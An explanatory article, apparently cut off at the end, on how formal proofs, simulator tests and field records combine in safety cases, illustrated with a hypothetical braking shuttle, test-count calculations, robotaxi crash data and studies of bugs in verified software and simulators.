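# Combining formal, statistical and operational evidence in safety arguments: dependence, common causes and limits of validity

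## What a safety argument is and why its evidence is pooled

An assurance case, also known as a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written them, and developers of AI systems now do too. The evidence is usually mixed, and may include a mathematical proof about the design, a set of test results, and a log of how the system has behaved in service. Each leaves some doubt about whether the system is safe, so people pool them in the hope of reducing that doubt. How much pooling reduces it depends on whether the items would go wrong for the same reason and whether they hold under the same conditions.

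### Claims, legs and confidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. An argument leg is one line of support for a claim, with its own evidence, assumptions and reasoning, and a claim can have several legs.

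*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) treats confidence as the probability an assessor assigns to a claim being true, and doubt as one minus that probability. The assessor may be a regulator or anyone else who has to decide whether to accept the system, and two competent assessors can have different levels of confidence in the same claim. The same leg of an argument gives less confidence in a stricter claim, so "we are 99% confident" means little unless the claim is stated.

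Some safety equipment, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, sits idle until something goes wrong. Claims about such equipment usually concern its probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that it fails when a randomly chosen demand arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend pfd for these systems and a rate of failures over time for equipment that actively controls a dangerous process.

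A pfd and a confidence level are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. The pfd is a property of the system in its surroundings and does not depend on whether anyone has studied it, while confidence describes what an assessor knows and changes with every test result.

### A shuttle that must brake

A hypothetical driverless shuttle must brake for obstacles. A demand is an obstacle appearing in its path, and the shuttle fails if it does not stop in time. The claim is that its pfd is below 0.001, or less than one failure per thousand demands on average. Its developers have three kinds of evidence.

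Their formal evidence, meaning a mathematical proof or exhaustive check that a model or program meets a specification, is a proof that the shuttle stops in time if four conditions hold. Its speed is at most 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), its reaction time is no more than 1 s, the friction coefficient between tyre and road is at least 0.4, and it detects the obstacle from at least 20 m away. The arithmetic at the edge of those limits adds the distance covered while reacting to the distance covered while braking:

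$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = 8 \times 1 + \frac{8^2}{2 \times 0.4 \times 9.81} \approx 16.2 \text{ m}$$

That leaves 3.8 m to spare.

Their statistical evidence comes from a simulator. This kind of evidence uses results from a sample of tests to bound how often the system fails. The shuttle passed all 4,602 simulated demands, 70% of them on dry roads and 30% on wet ones. Operational evidence consists of records of how the system or an earlier version behaved in real use. Theirs covers 2,000 demands on dry and wet roads, with no recorded failure.

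The proof needs a specification that defines correct braking, and the simulator needs a test oracle, a procedure for deciding whether a test result is correct. The shuttle's developers derived the specification and the oracle from the same written requirement.

### What the proof shows

The proof covers every combination of speed, friction and distance inside its limits, including combinations that nobody would think to test, which no sample of tests can do. But it does not give a pfd. To get one, an assessor would have to know how often a demand arrives on a road with friction below 0.4, or with the obstacle first visible at 15 m, and the proof includes neither frequency.

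Littlewood and Strigini raise two further problems. A proof can be wrong, through human error or a fault in the software that produced it. An assessor who discovers that a proof is wrong learns nothing from this about the true failure rate, which could be anything from very low to very high. They expected better techniques to reduce the risk of a wrong proof substantially.

They thought the second problem would remain. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that description may not match reality. Mechanical engineers guard against this with a design margin, as the shuttle's developers do with their spare 3.8 m. That margin would cover slightly worn brakes, but it wouldn't help if a camera failed to register a pedestrian at all, because perception software has no measure of "stress" on which to base a margin.

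The proof leg is therefore open to doubt, and an assessor has little evidence for estimating how much. Looking back two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

### How many failure-free tests a bound needs

The calculation behind the number 4,602 assumes that the test demands are independent, that each has the same chance *p* (the unknown pfd) of ending in failure, and that the oracle catches every failure. The chance that the shuttle passes *n* demands in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

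The assessor also needs a prior, a probability distribution over *p* that describes what they believed before the tests. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the chance of the observed result, so after *n* passes the distribution of *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of that distribution lying below a bound *b* is the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below *b*:

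$$P(p < b \mid n \text{ passes, no failures}) = 1 - (1-b)^{\,n+1}$$

With *b* = 0.001 and a target of 99%, the assessor needs 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ to be at most 0.01. This means *n* + 1 must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), which is about 4,602.9. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is *n* = 4,602, the figure Littlewood and Wright use in their worked example.

For small bounds, the number of tests needed is about 4.6 divided by the bound for 99% confidence, and about 3 divided by the bound for 95%. Raising the confidence therefore adds far fewer tests than tightening the bound. For a pfd bound of 0.001, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests and 99.9% takes about 6,900. Tightening the bound to 0.0001 at 99% confidence takes about 46,000.

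A single failure among the 4,602 demands would have raised the doubt from 1% to 5.6%. Some industries would never do this calculation, since Littlewood and Wright report that the British nuclear industry treats any failure in such a test as unacceptable, regardless of the statistical result.

A classical version of the calculation avoids the prior and gives almost the same number of tests, 4,603, but its result means something different. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that classical confidence of 99% means that if the pfd were above the bound, a run this long without failure would have had at most a 1% chance of happening. This confidence is not the probability that the claim is true, which is what somebody deciding about the shuttle wants to know.

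The Bayesian version does give that probability, but the answer can depend heavily on the prior when the tests contain no failures. An assessor who is sure that the pfd is either 0.0009 or 0.0011, and thinks the two equally likely, starts with 50% confidence in the claim, whereas the uniform prior gives it 0.1%. Yet after the same 4,602 passes, the assessor's doubt is still 28%, because a run of that length does little to distinguish two values so close together. Zhao and colleagues warn that a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience can introduce assumptions that nobody has justified.

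The other assumptions are about the test itself. The mix of demands has to match the operational profile, which is the probability distribution over the kinds of demand the system meets in use. The shuttle's 70/30 split between dry and wet roads must therefore roughly match what it meets in service. The simulated wet road has to behave like a real one, and the oracle has to detect a failure when one occurs. If the oracle marks a collision as a pass, running another 4,602 simulations won't correct the error. Computing has made large test runs easy, and Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that this shifts the doubt to the test harness and the oracle.

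### When the failures are very rare

Testing can demonstrate a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, but many safety requirements are far stricter. The literature on combining evidence grew largely out of this gap.

The requirement that prompted much of it came from civil aviation: fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. The figure looks extravagant, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it corresponds to about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft carries many critical systems. They then asked what a period of failure-free running can establish. For an observer who starts in ignorance, the chance of surviving a further time *t* after a failure-free time *t*₀ is

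$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a system that has survived for some period has an even chance of surviving another of the same length. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the system must first be observed for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

The same holds for the shuttle with its uniform prior. After 4,602 passes, the assessor can correctly have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 and also expect an even chance of at least one failure in the next 4,602 demands.

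Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. They assumed a requirement of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a laboratory testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten.

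They found one exception. If inputs arrive rarely in real use but take little time to test, a laboratory can work through them much faster than they would occur in operation. For a system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second. A shuttle that meets obstacles only now and then is in a much better position, provided the simulator used to test it is accurate.

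Road vehicles brought the problem to a wider public. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the classical formula to miles driven:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Here *C* is the confidence and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

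That question takes the fewest miles to answer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles, which the fleet would need five centuries to drive. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before vehicles go on sale.

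### What a field record adds

A decade later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has nearly driven the 275 million miles. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

The distance does not settle RAND's question, because the record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes, from federal crash reports, a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road, and died after another car hit them. The Waymo vehicle may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to count this one. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect vehicles, one death raises the required distance to roughly 435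 million miles, and each further death raises it again. Clubic notes that Waymo has still driven too few miles to report fatal crashes as a separate category.

The record is much stronger for common events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, examined about 50 million of these miles. Without relying on a simulator or a model of the road, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

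These crash comparisons have limits. The average in the IIHS study does not show that robotaxis in Austin had a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers. Waymo's own comparison, which shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries, leaves out motorways and covers cities where it almost never snows, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. It also relies on an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers never report. IIHS president David Harkey said that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, as quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

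The shuttle's field record is much smaller. Even if all 2,000 demands were representative and someone would have noticed any failure, the testing formula gives only about 86% confidence in a pfd below 0.001.

### Pooling, and the calculation that misleads

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with bodies, formal evidence depends on how faithful the model is, statistical evidence on whether the sample represents real use, and operational evidence on which situations the system happened to encounter and what people reported. The survey also treats controlled experiments and benchmarks as a separate, "empirical" kind. It concludes that no kind of evidence is enough alone.

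Pooling is still attractive because, in the shuttle example, each piece of evidence seems to be strong where another is weak. The proof covers braking at every permitted speed but assumes that detection works. The simulator tests the software as built, including detection, but on an artificial road. The field record comes from real roads but is short.

Engineers have long fitted hardware with two different channels so that one works when the other fails. Littlewood and Wright describe using several argument legs as the same idea, and cite a British defence standard, 00-55, that suggested one leg of logical proof and one of statistical testing. Pooling evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues object that the RAND calculation leaves out everything a developer knows before road tests begin, such as the verification of a simple monitor that brings the vehicle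 to a safe stop. Littlewood and Strigini found that people usually combined such evidence informally and unconvincingly, and that even a rigorous combination would bring only a modest gain, far too small to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

There is more reason to pool evidence for AI systems, but it is also harder to do. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many capabilities of these systems only after training, so there is no complete specification against which to prove anything. They also note that an outside supplier may change the underlying model without telling the system's owner.

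Suppose now that an assessor looks at the shuttle's proof and its simulator tests. The tests give 99% on paper, but after allowing for faults in the simulator and the oracle the assessor settles on 90% confidence in the claim from that leg. The proof leg also gets 90%. Each leg has 10% doubt. The tempting calculation is to multiply, on the reasoning that the claim is in trouble only if both legs mislead:

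0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Two mediocre legs, each at 90% confidence, have apparently produced 99% confidence together. Littlewood and Wright single out this step as one to be sceptical of. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns more generally against pooling evidence "without considering dependence, common-cause failure, and mismatched validity boundaries". That warning covers two ways the shuttle's 1% can be wrong.

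A shared cause can make this multiplication wrong. Multiplying the two 10% figures is correct only if the second leg still has a 10% chance of misleading once the assessor knows that the first one does. If that knowledge changes the chance, as it very probably would here, the two legs are dependent. For example, if the written requirement defines an obstacle in a way that leaves out a person lying on the road, the specification inherits the omission and the proof still goes through. The test oracle inherits it too, and marks a run in which the shuttle fails to stop for that person as a pass. The error in the requirement is a common cause because it makes both the proof and the tests misleading. If discovering that the proof misleads raises the chance that the tests mislead from 10% to 50%, the chance that both do is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, five times the 1% calculated by assuming independence.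 Later work replaces the multiplication with rules that hold without independence, or with an explicit model of the shared doubt.

The other is a mismatch of limits. Every item of evidence has a validity boundary, the set of conditions, versions and assumptions within which it supports its claim. The proof covers friction only down to 0.4, and the simulations included nothing worse than a wet road. If the shuttle runs on an icy road, neither leg supports the claim that it will stop, even if both are sound within their boundaries and share no error. The two doubts of 10% were estimates for milder roads, so multiplying them gives no estimate for ice.

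## Recording what each piece of evidence shows and where it stops applying

The shuttle's assessor can tell that an icy road lies outside the proof and the simulator tests because the developers stated what each one covers. If they had reported only "proved" and "4,602 passes", nobody could have spotted the gap. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim about a robot to a particular configuration, environment and body of evidence, and warns against assuming that the evidence still holds after a material change. A short record for each piece of evidence shows which claim, configuration and environment it applies to. The people who produced the evidence should fill in the record at the time, while they still remember what they left out.

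### A record for each item

The record starts with the exact claim, meaning the narrowest statement that the result supports by itself. For the shuttle's proof this is a statement about a mathematical model of braking, which is a long way from "the shuttle is safe". The system version identifies the software, hardware and settings that somebody actually examined. Next come the conditions covered, and the assumptions that the producers took for granted without checking. The tools trusted are the programs and instruments whose faults could make the result wrong. The record also names who produced the evidence and lists the events that would void it, such as a software update. The shuttle's three records might look like this:

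| | Proof | Simulator tests | Field record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact claim** | In the braking model, the shuttle stops within 20 m whenever the four conditions hold | 4,602 simulated demands, all passed; 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 if the assumptions hold | 2,000 demands in service with no recorded failure |
| **System version** | Braking design for release 2; no running code | Release 2, on office computers | Releases 1 and 2, which the log does not separate |
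| **Conditions covered** | Speed up to 8 m/s, reaction time up to 1 s, friction of at least 0.4, detection from at least 20 m | 70% dry roads, 30% wet roads, no ice | Dry and wet roads on the trial route |
| **Assumptions** | Friction is constant during braking; the code matches the model; the specification captures the written requirement | Demands are independent and match the operational profile; simulated sensors and roads behave like real ones; the oracle, derived from the written requirement, catches every failure | Staff notice and log every failure; the attendant on board never prevented one |
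| **Tools trusted** | Proof checker | Scenario generator, simulator, oracle | On-board logger, which counts a demand when the shuttle detects an obstacle |
| **Who produced it** | Developer's verification engineer | Developer's test team | Shuttle operator |
| **What would void it** | Higher speed limit, weaker brakes, slower computer, error in the specification | New software or sensors, different mix of demands, fault in the simulator or oracle | New release or route, gaps in the log |

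The proof assumes detection from 20 m, so other evidence has to support that assumption. The entry on what would void the evidence is worth writing before the results come in, because afterwards a developer with a deadline has a reason to keep it short.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for components that learn from data. Each component gets a contract that lists its assumptions, such as sensor quality, maximum delay and operational design domain (the conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate), along with the properties its output should have. Engineers keep the contract under version control and revise it together with the model and its training data. Zheng and colleagues stress that the contract only documents what somebody would have to check and guarantees nothing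 by itself.

### Where a proof stops

A proof shows that a model of the system and its surroundings meets a specification. It applies to a moving vehicle only if the proof tool worked correctly and the running code matches the model. The specification, model, tool and code can each be wrong even when the other three are sound. The shuttle's specification could leave out a person lying on the road. Its model treats friction as constant, but a real road can have wet leaves halfway along the braking distance. A bug could make the proof tool accept a false step, and the shuttle's program could drop a braking command when a message buffer fills up, although the model never drops one.

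*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports where errors like these occurred in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers and that came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and specifications, checked each system for bugs found in the others, and ran the software while a test program reordered and duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

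Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For instance, Verdi's developers assumed that one network read would always return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those bugs could let an incorrect program pass. The remaining two were in the specifications. The team changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to switch off the function that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require that function.

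Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which are hard to get right, whereas mature systems without proofs had many such bugs. The proofs had worked, and the bugs were in the few hundred lines around them. Sixteen bugs in three prototypes cannot provide the failure rate for proofs that Littlewood and Strigini wanted, and because the search concentrated on source code and specifications, it may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system. But the counts suggest where to be specific when filling in the record. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend an easy check on the specification: deliberately disabling parts of the program to see whether verification then fails. If it still succeeds, the specification probably leaves something out.

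Engineers can close part of the gap between model and code with a further proof. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, did this for Copilot, a language used at NASA to write monitors. These are small programs that watch a vehicle and respond when it breaks a rule. Copilot translates each monitor into C code. Proving the whole translator correct would have taken years, so they built a tool that proves, after each translation, that the monitor and its C code give the same outputs for the same inputs. The tool took just under a year to build and exposed several bugs in the translator. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 where the monitor's definition gave it as 0. The proof does not show that the monitor enforces the right rule, a separate problem that Scott and colleagues call validation.

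### Neural networks and rounding

If the shuttle detects obstacles with a neural network, the first difference between the model and the running program is in the arithmetic. Most verifiers, the proof tools for neural networks, treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in the common 32-bit format and 1 in a 64-bit format. The result also depends on the order of operations, which parallel hardware can change from one run to the next.

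Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be wrong about a deployed network even when it is right about the real-number version. They tested several leading verifiers and found none reliable for every environment in which a network might run. They used networks built to expose this weakness, so their results show that such guarantees can fail in deployment, but not how often they fail for ordinary networks.

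Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a better idea of ordinary use. Murray studied certificates of robustness, which guarantee that no change to an image up to a given size ε will change the label the network assigns. The certifier calculates the margin between the top label's score and each other label's score, and a constant *L* that limits how quickly this margin can shrink as the image changes. It issues a certificate if the margin over every other label is greater than *L* × ε.

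The certifier that Murray tested had its own machine-checked proof. It came from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which also reports bugs in an earlier certifier, including one that could lead to certificates for images that were not robust. Even so, Murray found certified images that a change within the certified size could push into another class. For normally trained networks, these changes were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the sizes of 0.14 to 0.3 at which researchers usually evaluate such networks. A search at the usual sizes found no false certificates. Murray then altered the networks' weights as an adversary might, in a way that barely reduced their accuracy, and the same search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates. The certifier's checks do not cover rounding, so they could not distinguish the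 altered networks from the normal ones.

Rounding is therefore a minor problem for an ordinary network in 32-bit arithmetic, but a larger one in coarser arithmetic. At 16 bits, Murray's false certificates appeared at sizes up to about 0.009. Vehicles and other devices with small computers often need such coarse arithmetic, and developers convert networks to it by quantising them. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) points out that verification mostly takes place on servers and desktop computers, and that quantising a network for the device can change how it classifies inputs near a decision boundary and invalidate the guarantee.

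Murray also built a certifier that allows for rounding. Allowing for rounding reduced the number of certificates only slightly on five of six benchmark models, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the share of images certified fell by 27.2 percentage points. At 16 bits the certifier certified nothing. The theory behind it has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies the theory does not. Each repair in this line of work has left a different part unproved, so the record must be updated to show which part that is.

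A more direct route is to verify the network's code, including its rounding, with general-purpose software verifiers. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code for which the right answers were known. On average, the tools were right on 11% of them, were wrong on 3% and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. Most of the tools had improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the team released an earlier version of the benchmark. For now, a record that lists "formally verified" should also name the verifier and its version, along with the number format, processor and software library that will be used to run the network.

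### Where a test result stops

The shuttle's 4,602 demands are a sample of what a scenario generator produces. The calculation that gave 99% confidence treated them as independent, but if the generator built them by varying the speed and light in 50 basic scenes, they are less varied than their number suggests. The record should describe how the test team drew the sample, what the generator cannot produce, and whether anyone discarded or repeated runs. An assessor can sometimes reweight the results to fit a different mix of demands, but only for conditions in the sample.

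The oracle can also be wrong. One of the two specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was in a Chapar program that should have checked that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was. The program checked for the post instead of the photo, inside a branch that ran only when the post was available, so the check could never fail.

An oracle that misses only some failures does less damage. Suppose it catches each failure with probability *q*, at random. The chance of recording a pass on any demand is then 1 − *qp*, where *p* is the pfd, and with the uniform prior the confidence after *n* recorded passes is very nearly

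$$P(p < b \mid n \text{ recorded passes}) \approx 1 - (1 - qb)^{\,n+1}$$

With *q* = 0.5, the shuttle's 4,602 passes give 90% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 instead of 99%. The developers would need about 9,200 passes to reach 99% again. More testing helps here only because the oracle's misses are random, so it would not help with the person lying on the road, whom the oracle misses every time.

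Simulator fidelity is harder to put into a formula, but in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured its effect by running the same driving software on a small vehicle on indoor tracks and on a digital copy of the vehicle in simulation. One course had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. Software that located obstacles with a depth sensor passed all eight simulated runs on this course but failed four of eight real ones, hitting an obstacle in two and leaving the road in two.

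To find the cause, they gave the software the true positions of the obstacles, and it then passed every run both in simulation and in reality. Errors in perception had caused the real failures, and the simulator had not reproduced those errors because its sensor data was clean. Braking was much less of a problem. The simulated vehicle stopped about 12% shorter than the real one, but the 2 cm difference was smaller than the spread between runs. If the shuttle's real braking distance exceeded the calculated one by a similar proportion, the shuttle would need about 1 m more, and it has 3.8 m to spare.

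In the same experiment, the simulator also erred in the opposite direction. A second driving program, a neural network that steered directly from camera images, left the road in all five simulated runs of that course but completed all five real ones. In a different room, it failed all three real runs but passed all three simulated ones. The simulator therefore underestimated the program's performance in one room and overestimated it in the other, so an assessor cannot correct simulated results by a fixed amount. The experiment used few runs and a tiny vehicle, so its percentages do not apply to a full-size shuttle.

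*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the same kind of disagreement between simulation and track tests of a real autonomous vehicle. The researchers ran two scenarios that had failed in simulation eight times on the track. Five runs broke the safety rule, and one of those ended in a collision. In another scenario, the simulated vehicle had kept at least 5.85 m away, but the gap shrank to 1.94 m on the first track run.

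A simulator that misses real failures creates what *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence, while one that produces failures absent from reality creates false alarms. The paper reviews 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% reported some kind of validation or measurement, but only 61 studies reported results from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even results from several areas do not show which differences change a test's verdict. The record should therefore state what the validation compared with reality and in which conditions, because "validated simulator" is too vague.

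The shuttle's wet-road tests are an example of a vague entry. A simulator set to a given rainfall rate does not necessarily produce realistic rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both the simulated rain and its effect on perception against real rain. Tests on a proving ground would use real sensors and a real road. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the surroundings there are much simpler than real traffic and that testers cannot reproduce the environmental conditions from one run to the next.

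### Where a field record stops

Operational evidence needs a count of failures and a count of the miles or demands during which they could have happened, known as the exposure. The two counts often come from different sources. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) took 648 Waymo crashes from federal reports covering June 2025 to April 2026. For the exposure, it interpolated from Waymo's published mileage totals and split the miles between four cities according to each city's share of all Waymo's driverless miles up to December 2025.

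Dividing the crashes by those miles gives about 10 crashes per million miles in Austin and 3 in Phoenix. But Waymo began carrying the public in Austin in 2025, so Austin's share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of lifetime miles, which would make its true crash rate lower than this estimate. Anyone who copied the two rates into an assurance case without the note on exposure would be comparing how long the two services had run as well as how safe they were.

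*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that adjusting for exposure could change the direction of a trend. The monthly count of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose slightly while the rate per million miles fell, but neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The mileage data covered only California from December 2020 to November 2024, whereas the incidents came from several jurisdictions and dated back to 2014.

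The shuttle's exposure is measured in demands, and the on-board logger counts a demand when the shuttle detects an obstacle. If the shuttle misses an obstacle, neither a demand nor a failure is recorded unless there is a collision or a complaint. The 2,000 demands are therefore weakest as evidence about missed obstacles, which are the failures a road test most needs to reveal.

Under-reporting, like a faulty oracle, hides failures. If staff log only half of the failures, at random, the 2,000 demands give 63% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 instead of 86%. Confidence is also 63% if only 1,000 of the demands involved release 2 and the assessor has no good argument that release 1 behaved the same way. With both problems at once, it falls to 39%. A log that separated the releases would at least show how much of the record applies to the current one. Monthly totals without details of each event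 would give the assessor even less information.

Human intervention can hide failures. When the shuttle's attendant presses the stop button, the demand ends without a collision. Suppose this happened ten times in 2,000 demands. The shuttle might have stopped by itself every time, or it might have failed every time, which would be a failure rate of 0.005, five times the limit in the claim. The operator should log each intervention as a separate outcome. Engineers can replay the event in a simulator to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on the simulator's fidelity. Filters on crash data can also hide failures. The insurance study kept only reports with the status "Verified Engaged", so it excluded any crash without confirmation that the automated system was driving.

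### Putting the limits into the argument

Assurance-case notations can record all this. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in 1998, an assurance case is a diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the boxes that record the limits of the case. A context box specifies how to interpret a claim. For the shuttle, it would give the route and the software release. An assumption box states what must be true for a claim, a step or an item of evidence to hold, such as friction of at least 0.4. A justification box explains why a claim or an argument is acceptable.

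In one example, the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and an assumption box reads "All hazards have been identified". That assumption matters a lot, since a hazard nobody thought of could undermine the whole argument.

Some limits apply to a step in the argument. Going from "the model stops in time" to "the shuttle stops in time" is sound only if the code matches the model. A condition that a step depends on in this way is called a side condition, or a sideclaim in Assurance 2.0, a more recent method for building assurance cases. Writing it next to the step makes it harder for a reader to accept the proof without considering whether the code matches the model.

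All of this makes assurance cases longer, and people may not read the assumptions in them. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the missing requirement in IronFleet, its developers replied that they already knew about it. They added a comment to the source code, but people who use the software without opening that file won't see it. Long lists also go out of date. Yan and colleagues point out that evidence boxes usually refer to a proof run outside the assurance case, so a change to the design does not automatically trigger a new proof, and the old result can stay in place.

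Yan and colleagues connect the proof tools to the assurance argument. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English. Software then turns it into a formal statement, checks it against a model of the robot's software with a suitable proof tool, and adds the result to the assurance case. When the design changes, the tools can repeat the proofs and update the case automatically, but a person must still rewrite any requirement that changes. Yan and colleagues tried this on four systems, including a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. Scott and colleagues' Copilot tool similarly produces an assurance argument when its proof succeeds, and it identifies the failed steps when the proof fails.

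Automation of this kind handles out-of-date proofs well and shortens the list that a person has to read, but it can't establish that the road's friction will be at least 0.4 or that the model matches the world. A tool can recheck whether the code matches the model, and the developers can measure friction and reaction time on the vehicle. The assessor can then concentrate on the few assumptions that need human judgement, above all whether the written requirement describes every obstacle for which the shuttle must stop.

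## Checking that the limits of the evidence cover the intended use

The shuttle's three records show where each piece of evidence stops applying. The next step is to compare those limits with the conditions in which the shuttle will run. Suppose the operator wants a year-round service and expects 60% of obstacles to appear on dry roads, 35% on wet roads and 5% on icy ones. The developers have no evidence about ice, so the assessor has to work out how much that 5% matters.

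### Mapping the evidence onto the use

A coverage map divides the intended use into regions and marks which items of evidence support the claim in each. The map below assumes that the simulated streets resemble both the trial route and a planned new route, that the simulator does not model fallen leaves, and that the field trial ran through an autumn.

| Condition of use | Proof | Simulator tests | Field record | Supporting items |
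|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or wet road on the trial route, friction at least 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| The same kinds of road on a new route | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Wet leaves on the trial route, friction below 0.4 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Icy road | No | No | No | 0 |

The regions need measurable boundaries, because "wet" could mean anything from damp to flooded. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from a hazard analysis, traces the hazards to conditions such as fog, low light and surface wetness, and turns each condition into an attribute of the operational design domain (ODD) with a defined limit. Friction is the obvious attribute for the shuttle, since the proof already uses it. But the field log doesn't record friction, so an assessor could only guess from weather reports which demands belong in which row.

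How finely to divide the intended use is partly a matter of judgement. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, recommends splitting regions until the system is equally likely to fail on any sample from the same region. By that rule, wet tarmac and wet leaves should be in separate rows. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically for a real system, and advises making the model as fine as is practical. Combinations of conditions also matter, because tests on dry roads at night and on wet roads by day cover both darkness and rain, but not wet roads at night.

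The last column counts items but does not measure their strength. In the top row, three items support the claim that the shuttle can stop once it has detected something, but only two support the claim that it will detect it, because the proof assumes detection. A separate map for each claim would show this difference.

### Why neighbouring evidence does not corroborate

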